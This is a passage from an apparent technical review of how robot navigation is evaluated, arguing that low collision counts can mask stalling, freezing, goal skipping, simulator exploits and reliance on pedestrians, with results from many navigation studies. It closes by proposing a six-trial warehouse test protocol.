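| Writes a program | 8 | 94.9% to 99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

The negative scores in the first row are weak evidence of reversed caution, because they come from only six of the 35 combinations of layout and route. Across all runs, the same models scored between −0.054 and −0.023, which suggests they ignored the type of obstacle. The program-writing policies did best, but on average they kept less distance from living obstacles than from fragile ones.

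Caution was missing even when the necessary information was available. When the researchers asked one model, Qwen3.5-9B, only for a suitable distance and speed for each obstacle, its answers had an SSI of 0.98. When it had to write the whole program, the values in the program scored 0.45 and the robot's motion scored 0.38. Asking for the values separately and inserting them into the program raised the values' score to 0.97, but the motion still scored only 0.39.

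The researchers found the reason in the programs, which in every task kept the robot outside the zone where it would slow down. For example, a program might keep the robot at least 50 centimetres from a baby but slow it down only within 30 centimetres. When the model chose the size of the slow zone after choosing the distance to keep, the lower speed could take effect in 59% of tasks and the motion scored 0.58.

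The models that output motion commands had a similar gap. GR00T N1.5 contains a vision-language model that its developers left unchanged when they trained the system to move robots. The researchers restored that model's ability to answer in text and asked it for distances and speeds. Its answers scored 0.573, while the robot's motion scored −0.595. A simple classifier using the model's internal signals identified which of the 18 obstacles was present 61.7% of the time, about 11 times the rate of random guessing.

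Finding information inside a system therefore does not show that the system can use it. An evaluator who read one of the faulty programs could easily have mistakenly concluded that the robot would slow down for babies. OSMA-Bench measures caution, not the ability to make a detour, and it tests fairly small models in simulation, so it supports this point about robots like A and B only by analogy.

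The scores showed that there was a fault, and reading the programs explained it. But the researchers had to run the robot again to find out whether their repair worked, and in one set of kitchens it worked less well. When they changed only the colours and textures, 24 tasks that the repaired system had completed without a collision became failures, while nine changed the other way. All 24 involved a child or a pet. The slow zones in these tasks had grown from 106 to 130 centimetres on average, and in 15 of the tasks the robot ran out of time without touching anything.

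## Whether few collisions are evidence of avoidance

The household robot failed those 15 tasks, but a test that counted only contacts would record 15 clean runs. People who think outcome scores are enough can accept that record, since the owner wanted no contacts and the success rate will show the failures. Those who infer capability would first ask whether the robot ever tried to get past an obstacle. Those who examine mechanisms would ask what prevented contact, which could be the robot's steering, a stall or a pedestrian who stepped aside.

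### Creeping, spinning and circling

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a neural network to drive a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across with eight infrared proximity sensors. The robot drove in a looped corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. Their genetic algorithm tested 80 networks per generation, then combined and randomly altered the better ones to make the next 80. Each network controlled the real robot for 24 seconds and received a score:

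Φ = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

*V* is the average speed of the two wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds, taking direction into account, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. Each lies between 0 and 1. The first factor is highest when the robot drives fast, the second when it drives straight, and the third when it keeps away from obstacles.

Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A robot standing still in an open spot would score the maximum for straightness and distance from obstacles, but its speed is zero. A robot spinning in place turns its wheels at full speed in opposite directions, so Δ*v* is 1 and the straightness factor is zero. A robot driving fast and straight at a wall scores low on distance from obstacles. These consequences follow from the formula, but Floreano and Mondada did not report runs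 with a factor removed.

Similar behaviour appeared in the first generations. The best networks drove straight at about 2 millimetres per second, out of a possible 80, and most of the others rotated in place. At 2 millimetres per second, the robot covers 48 millimetres in its 24 seconds, less than its own width. Floreano and Mondada write that these early robots could not yet tell walls from empty space, and that whether they crashed depended largely on where they started. If *V* is proportional to speed, a network moving this slowly scores at most 0.025, so any network that drove faster without hitting the walls had a large advantage.

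By about the 50th generation, the best networks drove complete laps without hitting the walls. Their speed never exceeded 48 millimetres per second, even when evolution continued to the 200th generation. The sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds, and at its maximum possible speed the robot would have moved 24 millimetres between updates, too far for the narrow parts of the corridor.

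The speed factor gives a low score to a robot that stands still, but it would hardly lower robot B's score. On the ten-goal mission, B drives fast and straight most of the time, usually with nothing near it, and waits at the pallet only until its software drops the goal. The Khepera had no goals, so its score has no term for reaching one. The corridor made the test demanding, because a robot that could only drive straight and stop would not have got past the first bend.

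On an open floor, a robot can also avoid collisions by driving in circles. Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina considered this possibility in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), where they trained a simulated robot with a depth camera in a five-metre arena. The robot received 0.1 for each step without a collision and −10 for a collision. Its minimum speed of 0.2 metres per second prevented it from standing still, but at that speed and its sharpest turn it would drive a circle about 76 centimetres across. In any clear patch of that size, it could circle for all 400 steps of a training run and receive the maximum reward.

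The researchers did not report any agent circling. To check for it, they also tested the agents on a circuit with walls on both sides, where a circling robot would hit something. Their best agent collided in 48% of runs on the circuit and 42% in the arena. But its circuit runs lasted longer, averaging 150 steps against 71, so it collided about once every 310 steps on the circuit and once every 170 in the arena, where it started close to obstacles. Nothing in these figures suggests that the agent had learned to circle.

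A second reward, meant to encourage fast and steady driving, was the robot's forward speed minus its turning speed at each step. Under this reward, the tight circle scores −0.32 per step, while driving straight at full speed scores 0.4. But agents trained with it collided in at least 70% of the arena runs, because they kept up their speed and turned as little as possible. Penalizing turns discourages circling, but also the turns a robot needs to get around an obstacle. The walled circuit doesn't have this side effect, because it changes only the test.

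Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues also trained agents to reach goals, and the best of these succeeded in 96.9% of runs in familiar conditions. The researchers switched off collision detection for that evaluation so that an agent could continue after hitting something. The agents in the collision tests had no goals, so neither evaluation measured how often a robot reached a goal without contact.

### Stalling before the goal

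A robot may have a low collision rate because it gets stuck on the way to its goal. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a learned driving policy with four older planners. The simulated robots crossed a 60-metre square containing 80 cylinders and 60 wall-shaped boxes, with enough space between them to leave a route to every goal.

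One of the older planners uses a potential field. It treats the goal as pulling the robot and obstacles as pushing it away, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. In front of a wide wall, the pull and push can cancel out. The robot then stops at this local minimum, although it could reach the goal by going around the wall.

A run ended when the robot came within half a metre of the goal or hit something with a force of more than 200 newtons. The researchers also terminated a run if the robot stalled for over three seconds or drove for over 150 seconds. The paper's supplement gives the results by distance.

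| Distance to goal | Potential field: reached | Collided | Terminated | Learned policy: reached | Collided | Terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60.5% | 5.9% | 33.6% | 92.2% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 m | 48.4% | 10.0% | 41.6% | 89.8% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 15 m | 41.4% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 83.6% | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| 20 m | 39.3% | 8.8% | 51.9% | 83.9% | 14.5% | 1.6% |

The potential-field planner had a lower collision rate than the learned policy at 15 and 20 metres. But at 20 metres more than half of its runs ended in a stall or a timeout, and a robot that has stopped can't hit anything further along the route. In the 20-metre runs that ended in an arrival or a collision, the planner collided 18% of the time and the learned policy 15%. The planner presumably stalled on some of the harder runs, so even this comparison probably favours it.

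The termination rate would be just as misleading on its own. A third method, which picks its next move by simulating a short stretch of driving, collided in 82% of its 20-metre runs, which is why only 2% were terminated. Jeong and colleagues report all three rates together, which prevents both mistakes. Their main text gives the potential-field planner an average success rate of 57.4%, but the four rates in their supplement average 47.4%. The learned policy's success rate is far higher than either figure.

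The 200-newton threshold is roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object. A robot that pressed against a wall with less force than that would count as stalled, so some of the terminated runs may include contacts.

If its software skipped goals after these stalls, the potential-field robot would have a record much like robot B's. Suppose an owner gives it a list of goals, each 20 metres from the last, and the software drops a goal whenever the robot stalls for three seconds. If the rates stayed the same, the robot would skip about half of its goals, all of them reachable, and collide on about one in eleven. It would reach the other 39% because, unlike B, it can steer around some obstacles.

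### Freezing in a crowd

People can make a robot stop even when no wall is in its way. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem: once the environment is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

A robot can freeze in a crowd because its planner predicts where each person will walk and keeps the robot out of those areas. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, so the areas grow until together they block every path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) recounts the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, unless its planner models how people and robots cooperate. In a dense crowd, a gap may open only once the robot moves and people make room for it.

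In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a planner that allowed for cooperation in 488 runs among real people. According to the paper's summary, it did about as well as a human remote operator at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, even though ignoring cooperation can make a robot freeze. A simpler reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

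Later researchers have tried to keep robots from freezing. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that predicts which pedestrians could block the robot, works out the zone where it would get stuck, and steers the robot around that zone. The method doesn't assume that people will cooperate, and its developers intended it for crowds of up to one person per square metre.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that the problem also occurs in thinner crowds, where the robot keeps moving but is too cautious or too aggressive. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. If the robot's planner assumes that the pedestrian will leave no space, the robot dodges when it could have gone straight through. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows why counting full stops isn't enough, since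 the robot arrives without a collision and only its travel time reveals the unnecessary dodge.

Engineers can also train a robot to keep moving, but it then collides more often. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot in a simulated ten-metre room where people repeatedly crossed from one side to the other. During training, a timeout carried the same penalty as a collision. In 30,000 test runs, fewer than 0.5% timed out at any crowd size, but the share ending in a collision with a pedestrian rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten.

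Stopping more often might not have helped, since people can walk into a stationary robot. A robot that stops for every obstacle may therefore have a low collision rate in a warehouse full of pallets but a high one in a lobby.

A frozen robot still has its goal and may continue when the crowd thins, whereas B has dropped its goal and left. With a time limit like the one in RoboRos's script, the frozen robot would skip its goal too.

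### When other people do the avoiding

The robots that stalled or froze at least had low success rates. A robot can also reach its goal without a collision because everyone else gets out of its way, and then both its collision count and its success rate look good.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a widely used method for moving robots and simulated people, assumes that each of two agents on a collision course does half of the avoiding. Malmir and colleagues point out that real pedestrians don't reliably do their half. Their comparison of crowd-navigation methods leaves out success rates because the published figures come from different pedestrian simulators and different models of how the robot moves. They also cite Van Der Meer and colleagues' finding that the model of human motion used in training markedly changes the resulting policy.

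Suppose a robot never steers and meets one person head-on in each trial. If the simulated people step aside 95% of the time, the robot collides in 5% of trials. Another robot that does all the avoiding itself, among people who never yield, might also collide in 5% of trials. The two robots could also have the same success rate.

Evaluators can tell whether a robot avoids people or people avoid it by using an "invisible robot" setting, in which the simulated people walk as though the robot were not there. A robot that never steers would then collide in every trial, while one that does its own avoiding and normally collides in 5% of trials would stay at 5%. Comparing a robot's collision rates with and without the setting shows how much it depends on people to avoid it.

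The invisible setting is harsher than a real lobby, where many people step aside, and some collisions in it may be impossible to prevent. For example, Malmir and colleagues' robot can't drive backwards because its sensors face forwards, so it may have no way out when someone walks straight at it. A planner that relies on people making way could also do badly in the invisible setting and still be the better choice for a real crowd. An evaluator should therefore use the setting to find out whether the robot or the people are avoiding collisions, and estimate the collision rate in use from tests among people who behave realistically.

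Unlike with goal skipping, a robot that gets this kind of help reaches its goals. Its list of missed waypoints would be empty, so the log that shows B's skipping would show nothing unusual. The robot gets no such help at the pallet, which can't move out of its way.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Simulators can also help a robot. In Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, an agent that drove into a wall would slide along it instead of stopping. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found that trained agents exploited this by pressing against obstacles and sliding around the corner. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line passed through a wall, so a slide could make the agent's path appear shorter than the shortest real route. On a physical robot, a bump sensor stops the wheels when the robot touches something.

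These agents touched walls more than a few times, but the two scores researchers usually reported, the success rate and SPL, did not count contacts. Treating a high score as evidence of avoidance would have been much the same mistake as treating a clean collision record the same way.

Kadian and colleagues tested how well the simulator predicted real performance. They built obstacle courses from cardboard boxes in a laboratory and made three-dimensional scans of them. They then ran nine trained agents in both the room and its simulated copy, 810 runs in all, and calculated the correlation between the simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rose in a straight line with the simulated ones.

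| Simulator setting | Correlation for success rate | Correlation for SPL | Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

With sliding on, nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. With sliding off, the simulation predicted performance on the real robot much better, without any change to the agents. The improvement may be smaller for other agents or rooms, because the researchers chose the setting that gave the highest correlation for these nine agents in this room.

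The robot visited five points in turn, and if it failed to reach one, it used a ready-made map to drive to the start of the next run. As with B's goal skipping, a failure did not end the tour. But the researchers counted every failure and started each run from a planned point, so one failure could not make the next goal easier or harder to reach.

Sliding is still on by default in Habitat. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) studied agents that have to find the place shown in a photograph. One design that had recently done well owed much of its success to sliding. It reached 83.6% of its goals when trained and tested with sliding on, but only 31.7% when trained and tested with sliding off. Another design, with a vision network pretrained to compare images, fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%.

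When the researchers trained the first design with sliding and tested it without, it reached 54.6% of its goals. Most of its failures were timeouts, and it had usually got stuck far from the goal, probably because it was trying to slide. When they trained it without sliding, it usually failed by stopping too early, more than a metre from the goal.

Given a list of goals, the agent that gets stuck would stall like the potential-field robot. The agent that stops early would move on from goals it had not reached, as B does, but its log might record them as reached because the agent had signalled that it was finished. These are inferences, since the agents had only one goal in each run. An evaluator could identify the agent that gets stuck from its share of timeouts, but would also have to check where each run ended to identify the one that stops early.

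### How much a low collision rate shows

A low collision rate shows that a robot rarely hit anything under the test conditions. Whatever the cause, this is useful to an owner who will use the robot under the same conditions. But a low rate is evidence of obstacle avoidance only if the robot often tried to get past obstacles.

Call a trial in which it tries to do so an encounter. Let *e* be the share of trials that are encounters and *k* the probability of a contact in an encounter. If contacts at other times are rare enough to ignore, then

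collision rate = *e* × *k*.

A robot that encounters an obstacle in half of its trials and touches something in 2% of those encounters has a collision rate of 1% across all trials. So does a robot that encounters an obstacle in only 2% of its trials and touches something in half of those encounters. The first robot is fairly good at getting past obstacles without contact, and the second is bad at it.

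A record with no collisions has the same weakness. The chance of no contact in *n* encounters is (1 − *k*)^*n*. If robot A touches nothing in 100 encounters, its *k* is probably below 3%, since a higher value would give less than a 5% chance of that record. Robot B may have driven as many missions without a collision, but it has had no encounters, so its *k* could be anything from 0 to 1.

Even a low *k* doesn't show that the robot gets past obstacles, because an attempt can also end in a stall. The collision rate therefore needs to be reported with at least one other figure. Most of the pairings in the table come from corrections that researchers made, but those for goal skipping and for people stepping aside are inferences.

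| What can pass for avoidance | Does the overall success rate expose it? | Companion figure or test |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still or creeping | Yes, if the test has goals and a time limit | Average speed |
| Spinning or circling | Yes, if the test has goals and a time limit | Straightness of driving, or a walled circuit |
| Stalling | Yes | Share of runs that stall or time out |
| Freezing in a crowd | Yes, unless the robot only hesitates | Timeout rate and travel time |
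| Skipping goals | Only as far as the test includes detour goals | Success rate on detour goals |
| Other people stepping aside | No | Collision rate with the robot invisible |
| Sliding along walls | No | Number of contacts, and success rate with sliding off |

The outcome view works well in the first four rows, where a test with goals and a time limit reveals most of the failures without any study of the robot's software. It works less well where the robot reaches its goal with help from people or the simulator. No success rate from the original setting measures how much that help contributed, so the evaluator has to remove the help and repeat the test, as the capability view recommends.

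Robot B would also pass several of the checks that expose the other robots. It drives fast and straight, it needs no help from pedestrians or sliding, and its software drops each blocked goal before the time runs out. An evaluator who reported its collisions, speed, travel time and timeout rate could still miss the problem, because none of those figures measures how many detour goals it reached.

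## Whether learned navigation robots steer around obstacles

Robot B is more than a textbook case because not every robot in use can get around a pallet. Programmed robots whose planners search for a route can, but learned policies had mixed results in tests from 2025 and 2026. Several well-known models often hit obstacles that appeared after someone recorded their route, while some newer systems get past most of them.

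### Driving from camera images

A visual navigation model is a neural network that computes a robot's next movement from camera images. It receives the current image, a few earlier ones and a picture of the goal. It returns a point to drive to, or a short series of points, and some models also estimate the distance to the goal. On longer routes, the robot follows a chain of stored images.

Engineers train these models to imitate recordings of people driving robots by remote control. GNM and ViNT, two widely used models, learned from about 70 and 80 hours of such recordings, respectively. NoMaD extends ViNT with a method that generates several possible paths from random noise. People driving a robot seldom hit anything, so the recordings contain few collisions or recoveries from them.

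### Five models on two robots

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, tested GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and two later models, NaviBridger and CrossFormer, without further training. Bunker, a tracked vehicle, drove along a 3.7-metre corridor, around a 28-metre office loop and through a snowy car park. Spot, a four-legged robot, climbed a staircase and walked what the researchers call the arena, a 20-metre course past several open doors. A person first steered the robot along each route to record the images.

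A trial ended at the first contact, so it could include at most one collision. The researchers report collision counts for the corridor and the office loop. They also counted how often a model signalled arrival, whether or not it had arrived.

| Model | Corridor: collided | Corridor: signalled arrival | Office loop: collided | Office loop: signalled arrival | Office loop: average distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
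| GNM | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9.5 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.5 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7.2 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers acknowledge that these samples are small. A model that collides in 60% of trials still has about a 6% chance of getting through three trials without a collision. In the office loop, ViNT had one collision and NoMaD had two, which is too small a difference to rank them. NaviBridger had nine, and the difference between that and ViNT's one is hard to attribute to chance.

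The corridor results may also be weaker evidence of poor steering than they seem. The route was a straight line towards a cardboard box. NoMaD drove more than five metres on average, ended about half a metre from the goal and never signalled arrival, so it may have hit something because it didn't recognise where to stop. In the office loop, the models hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars, which suggests a real weakness in avoiding obstacles. Guerrier and colleagues attribute this weakness to training data with too few collisions and to networks that don't explicitly represent the shape of the space.

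The Bunker robot had no collision protection, while Spot's built-in controller prevented collisions. NoMaD therefore collided in every corridor trial on Bunker, but had no collisions on Spot in the arena. It signalled arrival in all five arena trials, at an average of 8 metres from the goal. CrossFormer also signalled arrival in all five of its arena trials, at an average of 10.6 metres from the goal. An evaluator who counted only contacts and finished runs would give both models a perfect record in the arena.

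Of the published results on these models, this one is closest to robot B's record, but the causes differ: the models seem to have mistaken one doorway for another, whereas B gives up because something is in its way. The two robots never drove the same course, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show how much a collision count can depend on the robot's other software. The same model can look dangerous on one robot and safe on another even though it steers no better.

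### New obstacles on a recorded route

The furniture in the office loop was already there when the driver recorded the route. A model that retraces the driver's path will pass a desk safely because the driver did, even if it can't steer around a desk in a new place. Researchers have to add obstacles after the recording to find out whether the model can steer around them.

In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested the navigation models ViNT and NoMaD in a 24-metre corridor. With nothing added to the corridor, both models reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. With 15 boxes along the way, each reached the goal in only half of its trials. In another test, when someone stepped into the robot's path from the side, NoMaD collided in eight of ten trials and ViNT in seven. When a person stopped directly in front of the robot, both collided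 every time.

*SemGeoNav* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a four-legged robot over 11 metres. ViNT succeeded in 85% of trials with no obstacle, 90% with one and 40% with several. NoMaD succeeded in 75%, 50% and 0%. After further training on recordings from the same robot, ViNT succeeded in all 20 trials without obstacles but in only five of ten with several. Tests on the empty course alone would not have revealed the retrained model's failures. Each model had only ten trials in each setting with obstacles, and the results don't show whether a failed run ended in a collision or a stop.

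In *PixelNav*, Bakulin, Akhtyamov and colleagues (2025) compared ViNT and NoMaD with their own system, also called PixelNav, in which one network marks the floor that is safe to drive on and a conventional controller steers across it. They recorded a route in each of two indoor spaces on a university campus. Each method first made three runs with nothing changed. The researchers then placed an obstacle where that method had tended to drive in those runs, ran it three more times, and repeated this with a second placement. Each method made nine runs in each space, six of them with a new obstacle.

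The study's two main measures of how a robot handles obstacles are both collision measures:

- **ADC** is the average number of direct collisions per run. A collision is direct if the camera could see the obstacle at the moment of contact.
- **TDCR** is the rate of direct collisions with the newly placed obstacle.

Neither measure shows whether the robot found a way around the obstacle. A robot that always stopped in front of the obstacle would score zero on both, the best possible result. The researchers also report indirect collisions, in which the obstacle was out of view, and freezes, in which the robot stopped moving.

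| Space | Method | ADC | Indirect collisions per run | TDCR | Freezes per run | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ViNT | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 20% |
| 1 | NoMaD | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 70% |
| 1 | PixelNav | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90% |
| 2 | ViNT | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 2 | NoMaD | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 2 | PixelNav | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |

Bakulin and colleagues write that ViNT and NoMaD tend to "overfit" to the demonstrated route, which generally lowers their collision rate but limits their reaction to new obstacles. The totals are consistent with the lower collision rate, since PixelNav had the most direct and indirect collisions combined in both spaces. The evidence for a limited reaction to new obstacles is weaker. If TDCR covers the six runs with a new obstacle, the gap between 0.5 and 0.3 in the first space is probably three collisions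 against two. In the second space, ViNT had the same rate as PixelNav.

ADC can be misleading. In the second space, ViNT had the lowest ADC in the study, 0.1, but never reached the goal. ViNT and NoMaD both failed to take the right turn at the end of the route.

The goal-reaching figures can also include runs in which a person got the robot past an obstacle, because an operator corrected the robot's path by hand after a collision or a freeze. In the second space, PixelNav froze in front of obstacles 0.8 times per run and still reached the goal in 80% of runs. Bakulin and colleagues consider freezing acceptable because a later version could include a way to back out. If a developer instead added a rule that sends the robot to its next goal, PixelNav would act like robot B whenever it froze.

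Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2026) used larger samples in *SaferPath*, with 50 simulated trials for each model in each scene. With extra obstacles in the middle of the corridors, ViNT reached the goal in 80% of trials, NoMaD in 20% and GNM in 26%. ViNT averaged 0.8 collisions per trial, and a collision didn't end the trial, so it could still reach the goal after hitting something. In narrow, irregular corridors, all three models failed every trial, with more than four collisions per trial.

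In most of these tests, a model that can't get around an obstacle hits it. An evaluator who counts contacts will notice, so the models alone are unlikely to pass for robots that avoid obstacles. They could pass if someone added a safety layer that only stops the robot and software that drops blocked goals, because they would then behave like robot B. This is an inference from separate results, but stopping the robot is an obvious first remedy for a model that keeps hitting things.

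### A list of goals that allows no skipping

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that gives a simulated robot up to 32 goals in a row in a home it has never seen. The robot has a camera and the coordinates of its current goal, but no map. Each goal is four to eight metres away by the shortest route, so none is closed off by obstacles. The robot must stop within 36 centimetres of each goal to receive the next one, and the episode ends if it touches anything or runs out of time, so it can never skip a goal.

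If half of the goals in this study needed a detour, robot B would reach one goal on average before it got stuck. With skipping allowed, it would reach about 16 of the 32. Either way it would have no collisions per kilometre, which is better than any method in the study, so its inability to make detours would show in the number of goals reached and not in the collision rate.

The researchers compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises in the simulator. Here, the robot received a small penalty for collisions. The table gives results for 1,000 episodes in 50 homes that were not used to train any of the methods.

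| Method | How it learned | Goals reached, out of 32 | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT, adapted | Imitation | 0.10 | 465.4 |
| NoMaD, adapted | Imitation | 4.52 | 31.0 |
| NoMaD-Neg | Imitation, with some recordings of collisions | 4.61 | 25.8 |
| PPO | Reinforcement | 8.68 | 15.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Reinforcement, with a separate limit on collisions | 9.02 | 13.7 |
| DD-PPO | Reinforcement on more computers | 13.90 | 8.7 |
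| DDPPO-DAV2 | As DD-PPO, with distances estimated from the image | 20.79 | 3.6 |

Every method that learned by practice did better than every method that learned by imitation, although the networks that practised without estimated distances were smaller than the ones that imitated. Lee and colleagues conclude that interacting with the surroundings helps substantially. That fits the suspicion about missing collisions in recorded drives, since a robot hits many things while practising. Replacing about 6% of NoMaD's recordings with ones that end in a collision also helped, but only a little.

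The best method drove about 280 metres between collisions. Its average of 20.79 goals implies about a 97% chance of success at each goal, if the chance is the same every time. A robot this good can clearly get around furniture, but it would usually fail to finish the list. B could finish any list if its software let it skip goals, so ranking the two by finished missions alone would wrongly put B first.

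ViNT's result here does not reliably predict how the versions tested by other researchers will perform. Lee and colleagues replaced its goal image with coordinates and retrained it on simulated drives. They also made the same change to NoMaD and tested it on a real wheeled robot in offices and a house, over 20 episodes of five goals each. The version trained on both real and simulated recordings reached the first goal in 75% of episodes, averaged 1.3 goals per episode, and collided about once every five metres.

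### Fewer collisions with no loss of arrivals

A drop in collisions suggests better steering only if the robot still reaches its goal about as often. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) measured both collisions and success for RING, a policy that searches a home for a named object. They trained it in simulation on a million randomly generated robot bodies, then compared versions trained with and without a small collision penalty, testing them on 2,000 bodies in 2,000 scenes. With the penalty, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 46.9% to 60.6%. The success rate went from 67.6% to 66.3%, a difference small enough to be chance in a test of that size, so the robot was not avoiding collisions by giving up on the goal.

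The study also reports a "collision rate" that fell from 7.77% to 4.03%. This rate probably counts individual movements. It can't be the share of episodes with a contact, because that fell from 53.1% to 39.4% by the figures above. Readers who compare collision rates across studies could easily confuse the two measures.

RING also made visible detours. When a bed stood in the way, a low four-legged robot walked under it and a taller one went around. A third robot, with a tall body but a low camera, tried to go under, hit the bed and then went around. These are single examples, but the third robot kept its goal after hitting an obstacle and found another way there, which B never does.

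Kim and colleagues' CARE system adds obstacle avoidance to an existing model without retraining it. It estimates distances from the camera image and calculates a push away from nearby obstacles, much as a potential-field planner does. It then turns the model's planned path in that direction, up to a limit. If the turn is sharp, the robot first rotates on the spot. In the corridor with boxes, CARE raised the arrival rate for both models on all three robots tested, in one case from 20% to 50% and in another from 70% to 100%. Kim and colleagues count an arrival even if the robot hit something on the way, but the LoCoBot hit nothing when it used CARE. Runs with CARE took up to 24% longer.

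In another test, robots wandered among boxes without a goal, and the LoCoBot's average distance before its first collision rose from 2 metres to almost 22. This is weaker evidence of avoidance, since a robot driving in circles would also travel far without a collision.

SaferPath, from the study by Zhang and colleagues, is another layer on top of an existing model. It adjusts the model's path to keep the robot on open floor. If it finds no safe path, the robot stops, as B does at an obstacle, but then turns towards the side with more free space until a path appears. In the narrow corridors, ViNT with the full system reached the goal in 80% of trials and averaged 0.16 collisions per trial. Without the stop-and-turn step, it reached the goal in 70% and averaged 1.14 collisions.

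The table sets collisions beside arrivals for four of these comparisons.

| Change | Collisions before and after | Arrivals before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RING: collision penalty | 53.1% → 39.4% of episodes | 67.6% → 66.3% |
| CARE: added to NoMaD on the LoCoBot | 0.7 → 0.0 per trial | 50% → 90% |
| SaferPath: added to NoMaD, obstacles in mid-corridor | 2.34 → 0.06 per trial | 20% → 94% |
| RVN-Bench: PPO-Lagrangian instead of PPO | 15.5 → 13.7 per kilometre | 8.68 → 9.02 goals per episode |

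Kim and colleagues say that MonoNav, an earlier system, avoids obstacles so cautiously that it often completes fewer tasks than other camera-based models.

For other recent systems, the evidence is mainly a higher success rate. SemGeoNav, which corrects a model's path with a depth camera, succeeded in eight of ten trials with several obstacles, compared with four for ViNT. *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer* (Dezons, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a camera with a laser scanner and has part of its network trained to predict how much room each possible path leaves. Its success rate, averaged over three simulated environments, was 166% higher than NoMaD's. If none of its possible paths is safe, the system tries exploratory ones to get out of the dead end, whereas B would drop the goal.

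Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WAM-Nav*, trained a model that predicts both the robot's path and what its camera will see next. In cluttered simulated scenes, it reached 50.2% of goals given as pictures, compared with 43.4% for the earlier model NavDP, 16.3% for GNM and 8.5% for NoMaD. It reached 80.4% of goals given as coordinates, compared with 1.4% for DD-PPO. DD-PPO did well on RVN-Bench after training in that benchmark's own simulator, so a good result in one simulator may not carry over to another. On a real humanoid robot, WAM-Nav succeeded in 85% of 40 trials. The study reports no collision rates, but its examples of failure are collisions. In one, the robot overlooked a low obstacle close to its feet. In others, it planned a path wide enough for its camera but not for its body.

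Learned robots can therefore steer around obstacles, and the best do so far more often than ViNT or NoMaD. But most of the obstacles that researchers added to recorded routes required only a swerve. Adding CARE lengthened the models' paths by at most about 4%, whereas a robot that has to try the next aisle may drive twice as far, and a chain of images recorded along one aisle contains no picture of the other. No test on a recorded route appears to have blocked the whole passage, as the pallet does, so a model that swerves well around boxes might still get stuck at the pallet.

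### What the robots could do with an unreachable goal

None of these studies measured goal skipping, and most of their tests made it impossible. The robots usually had one destination per run, so they had no next goal to move on to. RVN-Bench gives the robot a list of goals but ends the episode at the first failure. In the PixelNav tests, a person stepped in when the robot got stuck. The studies also don't report how often a robot gave up on a goal it could have reached, or whether a robot following a chain of images skipped the ones it couldn't reach.

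It is therefore unknown how often current robots behave like B. Someone could build such a robot without noticing, particularly if the program that manages the goals relies on the model's own arrival signal. Such a program would have recorded all five of NoMaD's arena runs as completed goals, although the robot stopped an average of eight metres from the goal.

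## Tests that separate avoidance from skipping

An evaluator could find out whether a robot behaves like B by running six kinds of trial on the same stretch of floor. The proposed protocol below takes its parts from published test methods, but no one appears to have run them together, and the predictions are inferences from how each robot works.

### Six trials on one floor

Suppose a warehouse has three parallel aisles, each two metres wide and ten metres long, joined at each end by a cross-aisle. The robot is 60 centimetres wide. It starts at the near end of the middle aisle, and its goal is at the far end, ten metres straight ahead. The aisles are three metres apart from centre to centre, so the route through either neighbouring aisle is 16 metres long. The evaluator has a few barriers, each long enough to close one aisle.

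1. **Clear trial:** There are no barriers, and the robot has one goal.
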